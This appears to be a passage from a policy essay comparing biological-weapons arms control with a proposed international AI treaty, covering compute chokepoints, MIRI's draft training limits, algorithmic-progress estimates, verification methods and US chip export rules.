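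The same arithmetic shows the limits of verification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty *C* is 50. If cheating is worth 10, a chance of detection above 20 per cent will deter it. If cheating is worth 40, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. If cheating is worth 60, even certain detection is not enough, because the gain exceeds the penalty. Inspectors could then help only by catching the violation early enough for other states to stop it before the government benefited. The Soviet Union kept its programme going after Britain and the United States had confronted it, which suggests that *C* was low as well as *p*.

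A higher value increases the temptation, but it also leads governments to watch a rival's weapons more closely, which raises *p*, and gives each more to gain from restraining the other. The 1972 missile agreement capped weapons that both superpowers prized, and each could use satellites to count the other's launchers. The agreement left both sides with plenty of missiles, so it is not a precedent for giving up a valuable technology altogether. It does suggest that the objection is stronger against a total ban on advanced AI than against an agreed limit that rivals can check.

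### Could the value change?

Governments act on what they think a weapon is worth, and they can change their minds, although the argument so far has treated the value of each technology as fixed.

Biological weapons might become more attractive to states, but Cross and Carus think an arms race over new biotechnology is unlikely. They warn against technological determinism, the belief that states adopt a weapon simply because it has become possible. They also suspect that COVID-19 put governments off contagious weapons by showing how unpredictably a disease spreads. Biological work done with AI still requires slow real-world testing.

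But if usefulness matters most, as their theory holds, and germs are hard to use largely because nobody can aim them, then a way of aiming them would make them more attractive to states. Amodei raises the possibility that advances in biology will allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry. If anything like that became practical, the BWC would have to restrain armies that wanted the weapon, and its record so far gives little reason to be confident that it could.

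The most powerful AI, by contrast, might come to look less attractive. Some people who want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, expect that nobody could control it. If they are right, the country that built it would lose along with everyone else, like an army infected by a contagious germ it released. Rivals could then give up superintelligence for much the same reason that Nixon gave up biological weapons.

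Governments would have to be fairly sure that they would lose control of AI before the risk changed their behaviour. A leader who sees a one in ten chance of losing control and a nine in ten chance of dominating the world may well go ahead, especially if a rival seems about to. Biological weapons never offered so much, because even a successful attack would have gained an army rather little. Amodei calls loss of control a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. Anyone who agrees with him could still think the potential gains justify racing to build AI.

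Rivals would also need to share a perception of the risk. Lewis, writing for CEPA, calls this the first condition for any agreement on AI, and says the Cuban Missile Crisis created such a perception for nuclear weapons. China has expressed concern about the weaponization of AI, but in Lewis's judgement it believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

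## Does the chip supply chain make AI easier to verify than biology?

Rivals who agreed that AI was dangerous would still want to check on each other before giving anything up. Inspectors have struggled to do this in biology, partly because work on germs doesn't need much expensive or conspicuous equipment. AI, at least as companies build it today, needs a lot of expensive and conspicuous hardware, and people who design AI treaties put much of their hope in that difference.

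### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can begin by weighing a country's enriched uranium. The country cannot make more without a large plant, and a missing quantity is a reason for alarm. A similar inventory of germs would mean very little, because a vial that nobody misses can grow into a large batch within days.

The equipment for making biological weapons is as ordinary as a brewery's, and a small weapons programme needs only a few rooms, with no unusual building or power supply that would reveal it. Staff can kill a culture with heat or bleach, and honest laboratories sterilise their equipment all the time, so an inspector learns almost nothing from finding a clean tank. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, with no outsiders watching, and UN inspectors never established exactly how much it had made.

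### What makes chips easier to track

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling those chips and argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected and measured, and people can be denied access to it.

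Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can pick up. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of measurement, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The biggest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. But a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

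Compute is excludable because a government can stop a chip from reaching a buyer, which it can't do with a published algorithm. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though some have still arrived through third countries.

People can measure the computing used to train a model by counting its arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although regulators still rely on the developers' own figures.

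Many writers add the concentrated supply chain, which Ansari treats separately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls everything downstream:

- Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the version that most AI chips use.
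- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- Two or three companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

Inspectors at a handful of factories could count most new AI chips as they came off the line. Unlike a pathogen, a chip such as the H100 can't be used to grow more copies of itself.

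### Did biology have chokepoints too?

Biology has had something like this too. Since 1985, governments in the Australia Group have coordinated controls on exports that could help a country make chemical weapons, and they later added germs and biological equipment such as large fermentation tanks. Russia and China are not members.

Supply records also gave the UN inspectors in Iraq their best evidence. The records showed that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for much of it, and its 1995 admission followed. The inspectors were tracking quantities of a material, much as an AI inspector would count chips. But Iraq had bought the growth medium abroad, and a country with its own large biotechnology industry would leave inspectors much less evidence of this kind.

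DNA synthesis is a newer chokepoint. Companies make DNA to order, and many compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms before filling it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening by placing disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and 36 of 38 providers filled them. The pieces were harmless on their own, and a virologist would still have needed skill to assemble them. Better screening rules could fix much of the problem. But the test shows how easily disguised orders can get through when a chokepoint consists of dozens of competing firms, and screening cannot stop anyone from growing a germ they already have.

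So biology has chokepoints, but they leak. Chips have tighter ones because few firms can make them, and that could change.

### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues list the chip firms because their proposal depends on those firms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

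The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The best models in 2025 already used more than that. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. A developer would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing.

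To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the limits on training. An H100 running at a realistic but fairly optimistic speed does about 10^15 useful operations per second, so the time in seconds that 16 of them need for a run of *C* operations is

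$$t = \frac{C}{16 \times 10^{15}}.$$

The owner of 16 unmonitored chips could quite easily reach the range where the treaty requires permission, since 10^22 operations would take about a week. Reaching the range it bans, at 10^24 operations, would take about two years.

### What better algorithms do to the numbers

The treaty limits operations, but the danger comes from what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons of models, a method its authors call quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end.

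The newest estimate is also tenfold a year. It is the best guess in an Epoch AI opinion piece, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies that range, and the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed, to a model that takes 10^24 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 16 H100s, one year from now | Two years from now | Wait until they need only a week |
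|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI's low end) | 1 year | 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 3× (the draft agreement) | 8 months | 11 weeks | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10 weeks | 1 week | 2 years |
| 50× (Epoch AI's high end) | 2 weeks | 7 hours | 1.2 years |

At the best guess, a model that takes two years to train on unmonitored chips today would take a week by the end of 2028. That alone would not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, but a fixed limit only works for a time. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations to train today, to use an invented number, and that requirement fell tenfold a year, it would drop below the 10^24 limit after three years. After five, 16 chips could train the model in a week.

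Hidden projects might gain less from algorithmic progress than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past improvement to a couple of changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. At 10^16 operations, the gain over ten years may have been only twentyfold. For runs of about 10^23 operations, the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year, which would lengthen the table's two-year wait to nearly six years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, as Epoch AI points out, so the 2.2 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

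Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their draft treaty also bans research that would make training much cheaper, and they would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and keeping track of where AI specialists work. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Perhaps it is, but work on a new training method can start on a whiteboard, and an inspector would have to judge its purpose. The treaty's chip counting therefore depends on a research ban that faces the same difficulty as the BWC.

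### What inspectors cannot do yet

Even counting chips is harder than it sounds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. As this gets easier, giant data centres become less necessary and compute becomes harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

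Such a search would probably work only for large sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, but the limit they propose is 16.

An inspector who has found the chips must still work out what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model, which the treaty might forbid, or run an existing one to answer questions, which it would allow. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators were not trying to hide anything, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who were.

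Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising, and simple, for inspectors to limit the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still send text answers to users but could not join a larger training run. This limit would not reveal whether an existing model was doing something dangerous, such as designing its successor. Scher and colleagues set that worry aside in August 2025 because the models of the time did not seem capable enough. The worry is harder to set aside now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

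Much of the technology for closer checks does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check on a country's AI work. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so even if the technical methods worked, the 16-chip limit would have to be checked largely by other means.

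Ansari cites estimates that a counter built into the chip to record how many operations it has done could take 18 months to four years to develop. It would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total would be about five and a half to eight years, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is that a fixed training limit loses most of its effect in two years.

Physical inspections could start much sooner, and Scher and Thiergart argue that these can often substitute for the missing technology. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This seems right for big declared sites. For hidden ones, a treaty would depend heavily on insiders and intelligence agencies, which also revealed the Soviet germ programme.

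A finished model creates another problem because people can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, like any other file. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Weights are the part of AI that most resembles a germ, since a thief who steals one copy can make as many more as they want. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They would forbid only large modifications, by capping further training of older models at 10^23 operations.

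### Who controls the chips now

Governments already use the chip chokepoints to hold rivals back rather than to reassure them. American policy towards China has both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to Chinese buyers by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In May, the bureau told exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going somewhere else, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain for the law firm Holland & Knight.

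A rule that took effect on 19 November goes further by covering chips that Chinese companies use but don't own. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed used above, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 15 days, so the rule would be far too loose to enforce MIRI's limit. But it shows that a treaty would have to record who is using a chip as well as where it is.

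The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. So the United States is tightening controls on hardware while dropping a specific control on weights, the part of AI that is easiest to copy.

Export controls also encourage the country they target to build its own industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces notable AI chips. Inspectors could count those chips too, but only if China let them into the factories, and pressure on ASML or TSMC would matter less. Ansari warns that a few firms may dominate chipmaking for only about as long as it takes to develop the verification technology. Taiwan's participation is another difficulty, since China claims the island and would probably object to its signing a treaty as a state. Scher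 and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The secrets that inspectors would see

Counting chips partly answers the American complaint of 2001 about undeclared sites, at least for large projects. It does little about the complaint that inspections could expose secrets, and AI may make that problem worse. A visitor to a vaccine plant might pick up hints about a manufacturing process, but under MIRI's draft, Chinese inspectors could read an American company's complete training code, and American inspectors could do the same in China. Both governments value AI for its commercial and military uses.

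Scher and colleagues list leaks as a drawback of their plan. They would let military and intelligence data centres have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. This is sensible, but it makes the checks least direct where a government would be most likely to cheat. Some technical fixes also raise political objections. Ansari, for example, expects many states to reject chips that an outside authority could switch off remotely.

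Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Nearly every country has agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. Baker concludes that states could also manage the secrecy problem in AI if someone first develops ways to check chips without exposing what is on them.

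Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium or count missiles without learning how to build a better bomb, but the surest way to check a training run at present is to look at the code and data, which could reveal how to build a better model. One proposed solution is to rerun parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The United States and China would have to agree on who built the data centre, whose chips it used and who guarded it.
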